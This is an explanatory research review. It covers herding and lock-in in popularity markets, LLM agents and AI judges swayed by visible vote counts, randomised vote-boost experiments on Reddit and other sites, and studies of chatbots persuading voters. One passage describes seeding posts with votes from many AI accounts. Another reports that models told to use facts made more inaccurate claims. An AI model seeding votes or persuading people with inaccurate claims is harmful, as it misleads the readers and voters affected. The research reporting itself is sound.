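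D = sum over all songs of pᵢ × log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

D is zero if the two sets of shares are identical. The researchers calculated the same measure from the original Music Lab data, using downloads instead of recommendations. On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence.

D grows faster than the shift in market share it measures, so a D nine times as large does not mean that models copied nine times as much. Suppose two songs each have half the market in the independent world. If influence changes the split to 60–40, D is about 0.02. If it changes the split to 80–20, D is about 0.19. The second shift is three times as large, but its D is more than nine times as large. The gap between models and people also looks smaller on the unpredictability measure. Models that reason step by step before answering were only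 modestly less predictable than people on average, while the other models were more than twice as unpredictable as people.

Models without step-by-step reasoning diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 diverged about as far as people did, while Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, diverged more than eight times as far as people. Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to diverge less.

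The next table shows how well two things predicted a song's share of recommendations under strong influence: its share in the independent world, and its share among the first 30 agents. (The early share is compared with recommendations from later agents only.)

| Population | Correlation with independent share | Correlation with share among the first 30 |
|---|---|---|
| People (Music Lab) | 0.56 | 0.72 |
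| GPT-5 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.12 | 1.00 |

With Gemma 3 4B, the other 690 agents almost entirely repeated whatever ranking the first 30 happened to produce. By this measure, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed closer to their independent preferences than people did.

Early mistakes also lasted longer among the models. Hashemi and colleagues split each world's history in half and checked whether choices in the second half were closer to the independent ranking. They were closer in 15 of the 16 human worlds. The average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the grid experiment and from about 0.58 to 0.66 in the ranked-list experiment. Some model worlds moved closer to the ranking and others moved away, and the average change under strong influence was near zero. The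 mistakes might have faded with more than 720 agents, but there was no reliable sign of this by that point.

The researchers use the human figures only as a qualitative benchmark, because the experiments differed in much more than the type of participant. People heard songs by real bands, chose how many to try, and downloaded what they liked. The models read lyrics of AI-generated songs, had to pick exactly four, and made recommendations instead of downloading. Under weak influence, people saw a grid and the models saw a list. The models' tastes were also more concentrated from the start, with an average Gini coefficient of 0.45 in the independent worlds, compared with 0.19 for people. A single design choice can also change the size of the effect considerably, since letting agents pick 12 songs instead of four cut their average divergence under strong influence from 1.19 to 0.75.

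List position also complicates the comparison between people and models. People in the independent condition clicked much more on songs near the top of the list, while most models chose almost evenly from the whole list. Some of the concentration in people's choices under strong influence may therefore come from position rather than the counts. If so, the fourfold figure understates how much more the models responded to popularity. Comparisons between models are safer because all 13 did the same task with the same songs.

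### AI judges that can see popularity

If an evaluator asks an AI judge to rate Reddit posts and leaves the vote counts in the text, the ratings may partly reflect the votes. The evaluator could then mistake the ratings for independent evidence that the popular posts are persuasive.

The size of the problem depends on the judge. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, showed AI judges pairs of answers together with a claim that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse one. They called a judge biased if the claim clearly changed more than 5 verdicts in 100, beyond those that change when the judge sees the same prompt twice. By this measure, none of the five language models from 2026 was biased, but five of eight "typed decision models" were. These models give a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text, and they cost about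 a thirty-seventh as much to run. The language model Qwen3.8-27B changed 6 verdicts in 100, while two decision models built on it changed 26 and 27. The lower cost of decision models would make them tempting to an evaluator with thousands of posts to rate.

The claimed majority in that test was fixed, so one judge's verdict could not affect the next. If verdicts add to a visible count, a moderate bias can create a lasting gap. Suppose a quarter of judges always choose whichever of two equally good posts is ahead, and the rest split evenly. The leader gets 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of the verdicts, and the first judge's arbitrary choice can decide which post leads.

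A judge's bias can also be hard to distinguish from a real change in the text. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) describes earlier work in which cues such as majority opinions raised judges' scores for incorrect mathematical solutions. An AI writer may also revise its answer after seeing what others think, so the study measures changes in the answer separately from changes in the judge's rating.

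The simplest precaution when measuring persuasive capability is to hide vote counts, awards, rankings and other judges' scores from the AI, and to show it the messages in random order. If agents can see popularity, it helps to run several separate copies of the simulated forum, because this reveals how much the ranking changes from one copy to the next. Adding more of these agents to a single copy may not help, as the Gemma 3 4B result shows.

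Hiding popularity does not make a simulated audience realistic, though. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) matched each human participant with a model given the same persona and information, and the models struggled to reproduce how people's beliefs changed. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) also found that models differed from people when judging arguments whose effect on people was already known. The independent worlds in Hashemi and colleagues' study gave very stable results, but a model's choices can be consistent and still differ from those of the people it represents.

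An evaluator who wants to forecast a post's success, and not just measure its persuasiveness, might show the counts on purpose. With most of the models Hashemi and colleagues tested, the forecast would probably exaggerate how long an early lead lasts, because the human crowds usually moved back towards their independent preferences and the models often did not.

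## Whether the better item wins in the end

If undeserved leads shrink as more people choose, a post that is still popular after a month is better evidence of a skilled writer than one that did well for an hour. A lead may shrink because enough later people pick the better option, which is self-correction, or it may last indefinitely, which researchers call lock-in. In most of this research, as in Music Lab, the better option is the one that more people choose when they can't see anyone else's choice, so it need not be the true answer.

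### Reversing the charts

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts let participants in their song market build up genuine download counts, then reversed the chart in two worlds. The most popular song got the count and position of the least popular, the second swapped with the 47th, and so on. They concluded that the false popularity became real for most songs, but that the very best songs recovered in the long run. People also downloaded fewer songs overall, presumably because the false chart led them to songs they liked less.

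Van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, reanalyzed the same data and reached a more hopeful conclusion. The reversal had put the less appealing song ahead in 20 of the 24 swapped pairs, and in all 20 the better song then gained ground. The song that had been first started at the bottom of a list so long that people had to scroll to find it. Among the second half of participants, it beat the song that had taken its place by 99 downloads to 58 in one world and by 75 to 74 in the other, effectively a tie.

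The better songs were still catching up when the experiment ended, so the two readings are compatible if one describes the songs' positions at that point and the other describes how those positions were changing.

### Why an undeserved lead shrinks

Van de Rijt's argument starts from a condition. Option A can keep its lead only if new people choose it at least as often as earlier people did:

chance that the next person chooses A ≥ A's share of the choices so far

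In his example, only 15% of people would choose A on their own, but by chance 95% of the first people chose it. If later people compromise halfway between their own taste and the crowd's, 55% of them choose A. That is still a majority, but it lowers A's share. The next people see less support for A and choose it less often, until B, the better option, is ahead.

How long this takes depends on how many votes were in the false start. Under the halfway rule, if the 95% came from 100 votes, most new voters prefer B after about 30 more votes, but B needs about 420 more to lead in the total. If the 95% came from 10,000 votes, B needs about 42,000 more. Recent votes therefore show which option is better much sooner than the running total does.

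Van de Rijt checked the condition against earlier experiments in which people saw a misleading or arbitrary majority:

| What people judged | Share who had already chosen the option | Share of the next people who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Line lengths, with everyone else giving the same wrong answer | 100% | 37% |
| Line lengths, with one person giving the right answer | 87.5% | 9% |
| Which of two urns a ball came from, after a large wrong majority | 90% | 77% |
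| The same, after a smaller wrong majority | 64% | 57% |
| Petitions with over a million signatures or fewer than 100 | 99% | 52% |
| Two samples of the same wine | 100% | 66% |
| A wine with vinegar in it or a normal one | 88% | 17% |

In every row, the second figure is lower than the first. The urn results are striking because that experiment closely followed the cascade model. Although people earned money for correct answers, they trusted their own evidence too much for a wrong cascade to last.

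These figures show that the leads would have shrunk, but not that they would have disappeared. A unanimous lead shrinks as soon as one person disagrees. In the wine test, if 66% of people would still prefer the praised sample when it was only slightly ahead, it would stay ahead, with its share settling at 66%.

Van de Rijt therefore ran a longer experiment, in which 5,068 people chose between the two options in each of seven pairs, including wallpapers, pieces of music and film stars running for president. He gave the worse option about 93% of the initial votes by inventing 100 to 138 votes for it and 7 to 9 for the better one. The first 100 people chose the worse option about half the time, but later people preferred the better option in all seven pairs. Over the whole run, 34% to 43% of participants chose the worse option, compared with 31% to 41% of those who saw no counts. Because these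 majorities were modest, it would have taken several hundred people for the better option to overtake the worse one in the visible totals.

Self-correction in this sense restores the correct ranking of the options, but not necessarily the size of the gaps between them. Van de Rijt accepts that popularity can exaggerate a small difference in quality even when the better option wins.

### When popularity decides what people see

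In all these experiments, people could easily choose the less popular option. Van de Rijt also tried a version in which popularity controlled exposure. Each of 550 people saw the options that two randomly chosen earlier participants had picked. If both had picked the same option, the computer recorded another choice for it without asking anyone. In two of the seven pairs, choices now locked in on the worse option.

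A small calculation shows why. Suppose A has 90% of the choices so far. Two random earlier participants both chose A 81% of the time, and they chose differently 18% of the time. If 54% of the people who see both options pick A, its share of new choices is 81% + (0.54 × 18%) = 90.7%, so its lead grows. If everyone saw both options, A would get only 54% of new choices and its lead would quickly shrink. Under this rule, a lead lasts whenever more than half of the people who see both options pick the leader.

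In the two pairs that locked in, 54% and 55% did so. With 550 people, 54% isn't clearly above half, so the exact number of lock-ins matters less than how little herding they required.

A feed is more like this version than like a page with two buttons. Music Lab's ranked list falls in between, since people could still scroll down to the less popular songs. MIT News described an analysis suggesting that the organisation of the test sites may have contributed as much to Music Lab's unpredictability as social influence did.

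Even so, the Music Lab worlds mostly moved towards the independent ranking in their second half. Van de Rijt estimated how strongly each world could have correlated with that ranking if the same number of downloads had come from people who saw no counts. The average gap to this benchmark fell from 0.20 to less than 0.02 in the grid experiment, and from 0.26 to 0.09 in the ranked-list experiment. In the one world that moved away from the independent ranking, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere stayed ahead of the song that came first in every other world.

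### The pull of a slight majority

Van de Rijt's choice of pairs also favoured correction. He picked options that were hard to choose between, but he needed to be sure which was better, so in all seven pairs the better one led by 19 to 38 percentage points among people who saw no counts.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues, who include van de Rijt, worked out what can happen when the options are closer. They define two quantities, where A is again the worse option:

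d = B's share of new choices minus A's, when the two are tied

M = A's share of new choices when it is just ahead, minus its share when it is just behind

M is the marginal majority effect, the jump that comes from merely taking the lead. They prove that lock-in on the worse option is possible if:

M > d

This is because when A is barely ahead, new people choose it with probability 50% + (M − d)/2. If M is larger than d, this is more than half, so a tiny lead tends to grow. The next table shows a case on each side of the condition, assuming that people react only to which option is ahead, not by how much.

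| | Small difference in appeal | Large difference in appeal |
|---|---|---|
| d | 10 points | 30 points |
| M | 20 points | 20 points |
| A's share of new choices when tied | 45% | 35% |
| When just behind | 35% | 25% |
| When just ahead | 55% | 45% |
| Long-run result | A may settle at 55% or at 35% | A always settles at 25% |

In the first case, A ends up ahead in only about 24% of runs when both options start with no votes. The majorities are also modest, unlike the winner-take-all outcomes in many older models. With the usual smooth curve of social influence, a slim lead for the worse option cannot last, although very strong influence can still lead people to choose it nearly every time.

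Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the condition on three experiments with several parallel worlds. The worse option finished ahead in at least one world for 27 of the 28 questions where M was larger than d, and for 5 of the 29 where it wasn't. The condition also explains why van de Rijt found no lock-in when people could choose freely. In his experiment, the pairs with a large majority effect also happened to have a large difference in appeal.

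The near-perfect score calls for caution because many of the lock-ins came from the political experiment by Macy and colleagues, which showed people only which party was ahead. Finishing ahead in one world is also a generous definition of lock-in, since a longer run might have corrected some of these results. But the other two experiments showed people the actual counts, and many of their questions still had a clear jump at the halfway point.

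### Questions people find hard

The third of those experiments is from Frey and van de Rijt (2021), *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*. People answered two-choice factual questions, one person after another. In the laboratory part, seeing earlier answers made individuals more accurate but majorities wrong more often.

*Appendix to "Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd"* gives results for each of eight sessions, on 25 questions that most people could answer correctly alone. These add up to 179 correct majorities out of 200 when people answered independently, and 160 when they could see earlier answers. Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, explain how majorities can be right less often even as individuals get more answers right. The extra correct answers mostly come in groups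 whose majority would have been right anyway, while a few groups follow a mistaken first speaker to the wrong answer.

Frey and van de Rijt ran an online experiment with groups of 100. Early mistakes on easy questions faded, but later answers did not tend to correct wrong majorities on hard questions. *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary from van de Rijt's university, EUI, reports that these majorities lasted through all 100 answers. That is a short run compared with van de Rijt's earlier experiment, but these majorities began with a few real answers rather than a hundred invented ones, so they should have been much easier to overturn.

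People also relied more on the crowd as it grew. A rise in the visible share of correct answers from 40% to 60% multiplied a person's odds of answering correctly by about 1.6 among the first 50 people and 2.1 among the last 50. An error that persists past the first few dozen answers may therefore become harder to correct.

Yang and Grenier looked at questions that 40% to 60% of people got right on their own. In these experiments and a similar one by another team, groups that could see earlier answers fell into two clusters, one mostly right and one mostly wrong, while groups whose members answered independently formed a single cluster. So when people could see earlier answers, a group's verdict on a hard question could easily have gone the other way.

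The marginal majority effect was strongest for the geometry questions, which required expertise, and weaker for matters of taste. A post about an unfamiliar law or a company's secret algorithm is more like the geometry questions, because most readers can't judge it themselves, so its lasting popularity may be weaker evidence of appeal than a joke's would be.

### Posts that last a day, and texts that are nearly equal

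The better post needs more votes to overtake an early leader, and a post on a busy forum may stop getting votes within a day. Under the halfway rule above, the better post takes the lead only after the total vote count grows to about 5.2 times its early size. If the first lopsided burst supplies more than about a fifth of all the votes the two posts will ever get, the worse post finishes ahead. Its final score is then weak evidence of which text was better, even though more votes would eventually have corrected the ranking.

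Writers can also respond to popularity before any correction is complete. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) had 1,008 people choose and edit small black-and-white images in 128 separate chains of 60 steps. In half of the chains, people could see how often earlier participants had picked each image. People in these chains made smaller changes, and the starting image influenced the chain for longer. Their images were also rated less attractive for most of the experiment, though this difference shrank or reversed near the end. If people prompt models to imitate whatever is doing well on a forum, an early lucky post could similarly shape later posts that compete with it.

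For two texts of nearly equal quality, waiting longer may not help. Suppose 51% of readers prefer text B when the two are tied, so d is 2 points, and M is 20 points as before. An M of 20 is towards the upper end of the jumps in van de Rijt's experiment, which ran from 7 to 23 points for five of the seven pairs. The slightly worse text then ends up ahead in about 45% of runs, and whichever text wins settles at around 60% of the votes. An observer who watched for a year would see a stable lead of about 20 points, ten times the real difference. Showing both texts to readers who can't see the votes would avoid this, but it would take nearly 10,000 of them to measure B's 51% to within one point.

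## Randomised boosts on live websites

Music Lab ran parallel copies of its own website. Researchers who can't do this with a live website can still give some randomly chosen items a small head start and see what happens to them.

### What a random boost can measure

The researcher gives an artificial lead, often just one vote, to a randomly chosen share of new items, such as comments or petitions. The remaining items form a control group of about the same average quality, so if the boosted items then collect more votes from other people, the boost caused the difference.

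Asking voters whether they were influenced is less reliable, because they may not notice the influence. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a survey in which Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on how they voted, but the paper's own experiment on Reddit suggests otherwise.

A random boost measures amplification and not skill, so it shows nothing about how persuasive the texts are.

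A boost can increase a post's votes by raising exposure (the number of people who see it) or response (the share of those people who vote for it). Suppose 1,000 people see a post and 5% of them vote for it, which gives 50 votes. An early extra vote might lead more readers to think the post is good, so that 6% vote for it. Or the site might move the post up the page, so that 1,200 people see it. Either change produces 60 votes, so we can't tell from the final score which one happened. Knowing how the site ranks its content helps to tell them apart.

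### One vote on a news site

In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) ran a five-month experiment on an unnamed news site similar to Reddit. They randomly gave each of 101,281 comments one up-vote, one down-vote or no vote.

The next person to see an up-voted comment was 32% more likely to up-vote it too. This is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 viewers would normally up-vote a comment, about 6.6 would now do so. The effect accumulated, and up-voted comments finished with ratings 25% higher on average. They were also 30% more likely to get a very high rating, according to MIT News.

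Glenski and Weninger point out that this site sorted comments by time, not popularity. The planted vote therefore didn't move a comment up the page, so the increase probably came from people reacting to the score itself.

The random down-votes, by contrast, had no clear effect on final ratings. Some readers added down-votes of their own, but others voted the comment up to correct what they saw as an unfair rating, and the two reactions roughly cancelled out.

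### Changed opinions and changed turnout

An extra up-vote could raise a comment's score without changing anyone's opinion of it, for example by attracting people who up-vote almost everything. Suppose a site has generous users, whose votes are 80% up-votes, and critical users, whose votes are 40% up-votes. The next table shows three ways a boost could raise a comment's score.

| What the boost does | Generous users (up, down) | Critical users (up, down) | Share of up-votes | Score |
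|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 40, 10 | 20, 30 | 60% | 20 |
| Attracts mainly generous users | 64, 16 | 16, 24 | 67% | 40 |
| Makes both groups more favourable | 43, 7 | 24, 26 | 67% | 34 |
| Attracts more of both groups | 60, 15 | 30, 45 | 60% | 30 |

The overall share of up-votes doesn't distinguish the second row from the third, but the shares within each group do. Generous users still vote up 80% of the time in the second row, compared with 86% in the third.

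Muchnik and colleagues could make this comparison because they observed the same users repeatedly and knew whether each one had voted up, voted down or abstained. Taylor, in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, reports little evidence that the boosts attracted a different type of voter. They did change the proportion of up-votes within groups of users, so changed opinion explains at least part of the effect. ("Opinion" here means what a user thinks of the comment, not of its subject.)

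The boosts also drew attention and brought in more votes overall (last row). This may help explain why down-votes did no lasting damage. People on this site tended to vote up, so anything that attracted more voters, even a down-vote, would tend to raise a comment's score. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, asked whether this positive bias was specific to the site.

Up-votes led to herding on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics, IT, general news or "fun". The economist Matthew Jackson wondered whether the subjectivity or emotional content of a topic explains the difference, but the experiment could not show whether it does. An evaluator who applied the 25% average to a political post would probably underestimate the herding effect.

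### Donations, ratings, awards and signatures

In 2014, van de Rijt and three co-authors published randomised boosts on four very different websites. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, they donated to 100 of 200 new projects that had no funding yet. On Epinions, which paid people for product reviews that other users found helpful, they rated some of 305 new reviews "very helpful". They gave awards to some of 521 highly productive Wikipedia editors, and added a dozen signatures to 100 of 200 new petitions on Change.org. A University College London press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014), lists the main results:

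| Site | Later success | Without boost | With boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter | At least one further donation | 39% | 70% |
| Epinions | Rated "very helpful" within two weeks | 77% | 90% |
| Wikipedia | At least one further award within five months | 31% | 40% |
| Change.org | At least one further signature | 52% | 66% |

The boosted items also did better on other measures. The sociologist Kieran Healy, who quotes the paper at length, reports that boosted Kickstarter projects received an average of 2.49 later donations, compared with 1.11 for the others. Boosted reviews received 14.9 positive ratings from other users, compared with 11.4.

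These gains may not all come from people copying each other. A Kickstarter donation also brings a project closer to its goal, which could make it more attractive to support. A Wikipedia award might encourage an editor to do more work and so earn more awards. On Epinions, the researchers chose only reviews they already considered very helpful, so the result doesn't show that a boost would help a bad review as much.

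The researchers then tested larger boosts in a second Kickstarter experiment. Some projects got no donation, some got 1% of their goal from one donor, and others got 4% from four donors. Keeping each donor's contribution at 1% meant that later visitors did not also see a larger average donation. The share of projects that attracted further funding was 32% with no donor, 74% with one and 87% with four. (Some accounts give 32% as the control figure for the first experiment, but the correct figure there is 39%.)

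One donor raised the share of projects that received further donations by 42 percentage points, to 74%. The next three together added only 13 points, an increase that was not statistically significant. This measure somewhat exaggerates the slowdown, because the share can't rise above 100%, and the three extra donors did halve the share of projects that got nothing more, from 26% to 13%. Even so, this looks quite different from the Pólya urn, in which a project with four donors would attract new ones at four times the rate of a project with one. The researchers concluded that cumulative advantage alone may not be able to produce extreme inequality.

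### A petition where only the count changed

The Change.org result was the least certain of the four. Boosted petitions got 2.32 further signatures on average and the others got 1.74, but the difference could plausibly have arisen by chance (p = 0.079). Van de Rijt and colleagues therefore wrote 400 petitions of their own for their 2016 study, all on economic inequality in the United States. They proposed four tax policies to each of the 50 states and wrote a moral and an economic version of each proposal. Over 100 days they launched four petitions a day and immediately gave each one 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures.

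They chose these numbers so that the boost could not change a petition's exposure. All the petitions had at least the five signatures needed to appear on the site's "Recent" list, and none had nearly enough to reach the "Popular" list.

Sharing is harder to remove, because a petition with 59 signatures has usually had more visitors than one with five, and any of them might have forwarded it to friends. In this experiment, the starting signatures came from a pool of 60 students and staff who supported all the petitions and had agreed to lend their names. A petition that started with 59 signatures therefore had no more of an initial audience than one that started with five, but its visitors saw a higher count.

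| Starting signatures | Later signatures per petition | From people who signed only one petition |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.13 | 0.47 |
| 23 | 4.06 | 0.51 |
| 41 | 4.33 | 0.62 |
| 59 | 4.49 | 0.81 |

Most later signatures came from people who signed many of the petitions, including one person who signed 321. These people probably did not judge each petition separately. With them excluded, the effect of the starting signature count was statistically significant (p = 0.005), but about 150 starting signatures were needed to produce one extra signature.

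This ratio makes the effect look tiny, partly because the petitions attracted so few people. Each row of the table covers 100 petitions, so those that started with 59 signatures drew a total of 81 signatures from one-time signers, 72% more than the 47 for those that started with five. Including repeat signers reduces the increase to 9%, but the absolute gain is about a third of a signature per petition either way.

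Van de Rijt and colleagues consider the effect too small to make much difference even to far more popular petitions. They would be right if the gain stayed at a third of a signature however many people visited. But if the count raised each visitor's chance of signing by a fixed percentage, a petition with a thousand times as many visitors would gain a thousand times as many signatures. The experiment can't show which is true, because none of its petitions had a large audience.

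The gain per added signature was larger in the 2014 experiment. At the 2016 rate, adding a dozen signatures should have brought in about 0.08 more, but the boosted petitions in 2014 gained 0.58. Chance could account for much of the difference. The added signatures may also have moved some petitions onto a list where more people saw them, whereas every petition in 2016 already qualified for the "Recent" list.

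### Votes that also move a post

A vote on Reddit changes both a post's visible score and its position. Glenski and Weninger ran a program there between September 2013 and January 2014 that picked a new post every two minutes and randomly gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing. A second program did the same for comments on posts that were gaining popularity. The researchers recorded the scores four days later and removed their own votes from the totals.

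| | Extra up-vote | Extra down-vote |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of posts | +11.0% | −5.2% |
| Chance that a post reaches 2,000 | +24.6% | Little change |
| Average score of comments | No clear gain | −37.4% |
| Chance that a comment reaches 2,000 | Little change | −46.6% |

Most of the 93,019 posts finished with a score of 2 or less, regardless of treatment. A single vote made the most difference to the minority of posts that did well, and a few very successful posts had a large effect on the averages.

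Glenski and Weninger attribute the gain for posts largely to visibility. This is plausible, since an up-vote moves a post to where more people see it and most votes on Reddit are positive. But they did not measure how many people saw each post, so they could not separate the effect of position from that of the visible score. They mention an experiment by Lerman and Hogg on the effect of position. When people saw posts ranked by popularity, small early differences led to inconsistent final ratings. A random order produced the least biased ratings but also showed people many uninteresting posts.

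Visibility could also explain why readers corrected down-votes on the other news site but apparently not on Reddit. A down-voted comment on the other site stayed where it was, so later readers could still find it and vote it up. In a long Reddit thread, only the top 200 comments appear by default, and one down-vote may push a new comment out of sight.

The results for comments are less reliable than those for posts. Each comment was supposed to have the same chance of getting an up-vote, a down-vote or nothing, but the three groups contained 35,704, 31,830 and 28,952 comments. Chance would almost never produce such unequal groups from about 96,000 comments. Either the program did not assign comments evenly or more of them went missing from some groups, in which case the remaining comments might differ in quality between groups. The three groups of posts were almost equal in size.

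The effect also varied across Reddit. Among the 500 forums with the most posts, an up-vote had a statistically significant effect in 22% and a down-vote in 21.6%, but only 5.4% showed both effects. A vote added to a post after an hour had about as much effect as an immediate one, but an up-vote on a comment had less effect if it was delayed that long.

### Awards from bots

*Field Experiments of Social Influence and Contagion with AI-Assisted Bots* (Oda, Tsvetkova and colleagues, 2025) describes planned boosts on Reddit, Wikipedia and the charity site DonorsChoose. Language models would help choose which contributions to reward and would write a short message explaining each choice. The Reddit results appeared in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026).

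By then AI had a much smaller part in the experiment. GPT-4 screened out posts on sensitive topics, but the messages came from fixed templates. The researchers had considered having GPT-4 write a public comment with each award but dropped the idea because its comments were too generic and repetitive. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how well AI-written messages persuade people.

It does test whether a boost changes what the author does next, which was one possible explanation for the Wikipedia result. The researchers selected 2,442 posts and comments and gave most of their authors a one-dollar Reddit award, either from an account that looked human or from an obvious bot. A message with the award praised the author's logic, empathy or integrity, or said the author had won a lottery. A control group got nothing.

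Over the next 12 hours, award recipients did not write more than the control group. People who won the bot's lottery wrote less (p = 0.009 for total length). When an apparently human account praised someone's integrity, that person's later contributions received more votes (p = 0.048).

Both effects are uncertain because the researchers made many comparisons without adjusting the p-values. They acknowledge that the positive effect disappears with a stricter test. The negative effect is doubtful too, since correcting for comparisons between eight kinds of award and the control group on just one measure would require a p-value below about 0.006.

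An earlier experiment on Reddit had found that awards did encourage people to contribute. It used anonymous awards and a larger sample per condition, and Reddit has since replaced its award system. Oda and colleagues also suggest that AI agents and increasingly commercial platforms may have made users more cynical. Whatever the reason, an estimate of a boost's effect can become outdated even on the site where researchers measured it.

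### Why the effects differ so much

A boost seems to help most when an item has no support. The first donor to a Kickstarter project made a large difference, and comments in Muchnik and colleagues' experiment received their single up-vote as soon as they were posted. The 2016 petitions all had at least five signatures already, so visitors never saw one without support.

The effect of a boost also depends on the site's design. On Reddit, an extra vote can bring a post more views, which the petition researchers deliberately prevented in their own experiment. They expected that exposure and sharing, combined with the visible count, could produce much stronger feedback than the count alone. Signatures from friends would probably have had more influence than those from strangers.

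People who want a post to succeed can exploit these effects by supplying the first votes themselves. Someone who runs many AI accounts could have them vote for each other's posts, and an observer might then attribute both the planted votes and the votes they attracted to the quality of the text. Van de Rijt and his co-authors warned in 2014 that companies might sell early endorsements, though they expected these to help less when a campaign already had some support.

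### Why no standard discount works

The 25% figure is the effect of one extra vote on a site where everyone can see the votes. The comments in the control group also had visible scores, so they could benefit from herding too. Removing 25% from an AI-written post's score therefore wouldn't show how well the text would have done by itself.

Suppose a post would get 100 votes if the site hid all scores and 200 if it showed them. One planted vote at the start raises the total by 25%, to 250. Dividing 250 by 1.25 removes the effect of the planted vote but leaves 200, still twice the total with hidden scores. A researcher needs an independent condition like Music Lab's to find that hidden-score total of 100.

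The average also comes from thousands of mostly ordinary comments. Early votes and ranking may have helped a post like the delivery-app hoax far more than they help a typical comment. None of these experiments measured how much they helped any particular successful post.

Skill and amplification jointly determine how many votes a post gets, so even a perfect record of its exposure would not let us divide the votes cleanly between them. Suppose a site shows two posts to 1,000 extra people each, and 10% of them vote for the first post but only 2% for the second. The extra exposure adds 100 votes to the first post and 20 to the second. The first post would have gained none of those 100 votes without the extra exposure, and it would have gained only 20 if its text had been as weak as the second post's.

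## AI persuasion experiments that control who sees what

Extra views bring more votes to a strong post than to a weak one, so a fair comparison of two texts requires equal exposure. Experiments on AI persuasion usually provide it. Researchers recruit people online and ask for their opinion on an issue. A computer then randomly assigns each person a message from an AI model, a chat with one, or an alternative such as a neutral chat, and everyone gives their opinion again.

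### What assigned exposure removes

This design is called assigned exposure. It removes most of the causes that make public success hard to interpret:

| Cause of success on a live site | What happens to it in the experiment |
|---|---|
| How many people see the message | The researcher sets the number |
| Which people see it | Chance decides, so the groups are alike on average |
| Ranking and position | There is no feed |
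| Vote counts and herding | Participants see nobody else's reaction |
| Sharing | Each person takes part alone |
| Luck | It remains, but shrinks as more people take part |

The difference between the groups is then the message's direct effect compared with the alternative. An advertising platform's own test may not meet the second condition, because the platform can show each ad to a different kind of person.

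In these experiments, nobody's answer affects anyone else's, so chance differences average out. This makes luck easier to handle than in a Music Lab world, where one early download could influence hundreds of later choices. If changes of opinion on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two groups of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.1 points. With 4,000 people in each group, the standard error is half that.

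### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots on voters before three national elections. In the United States, participants rated their preference from 0 (strongly Harris) to 100 (strongly Trump), then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the two candidates. The Canadian and Polish experiments were similar, but some chatbots had instructions not to use facts.

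| Election | Participants | Gap between the two sides' chatbots (points) | Gap without facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 2.2 |

Each gap is the difference between people who talked to one side's chatbot and people who talked to the other's, so it adds together two effects in opposite directions. Compared with a neutral chat, the average effect of either chatbot would be smaller. Most of the movement came from people whose chatbot supported the candidate they opposed. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

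The topic made a large difference. Lin and colleagues also asked people about a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without strong views on it, those who talked to a chatbot in favour ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those who talked to one against. Voters probably had firmer opinions about Trump and Harris. A score for a model's persuasive capability is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which issue it was measured on.

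The Polish instructions banned counterevidence and reasoned argument as well as facts, so the large drop in persuasion can't be attributed to the lack of facts alone, though it does suggest that chatbots persuade mainly through evidence. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, add that such a ban may make a model worse in general.

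### What makes a model more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. Because the researchers varied the models and their instructions at random, they could estimate how much several changes added to a model's effect:

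| Change | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o, instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Picking the most promising of several replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power for training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring messages to the individual | 0.4 |

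For the third row, a model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would change the person's belief most. This raised the effect of a small model that could run on a laptop from about 6 points to about 9, as much as an older version of GPT-4o. A developer who tests a model without such additions may underestimate how persuasive someone else could make it.

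The models that made the most factual claims were usually the most persuasive, but often less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The persuasion did not seem to come from the false claims. Telling one model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive.

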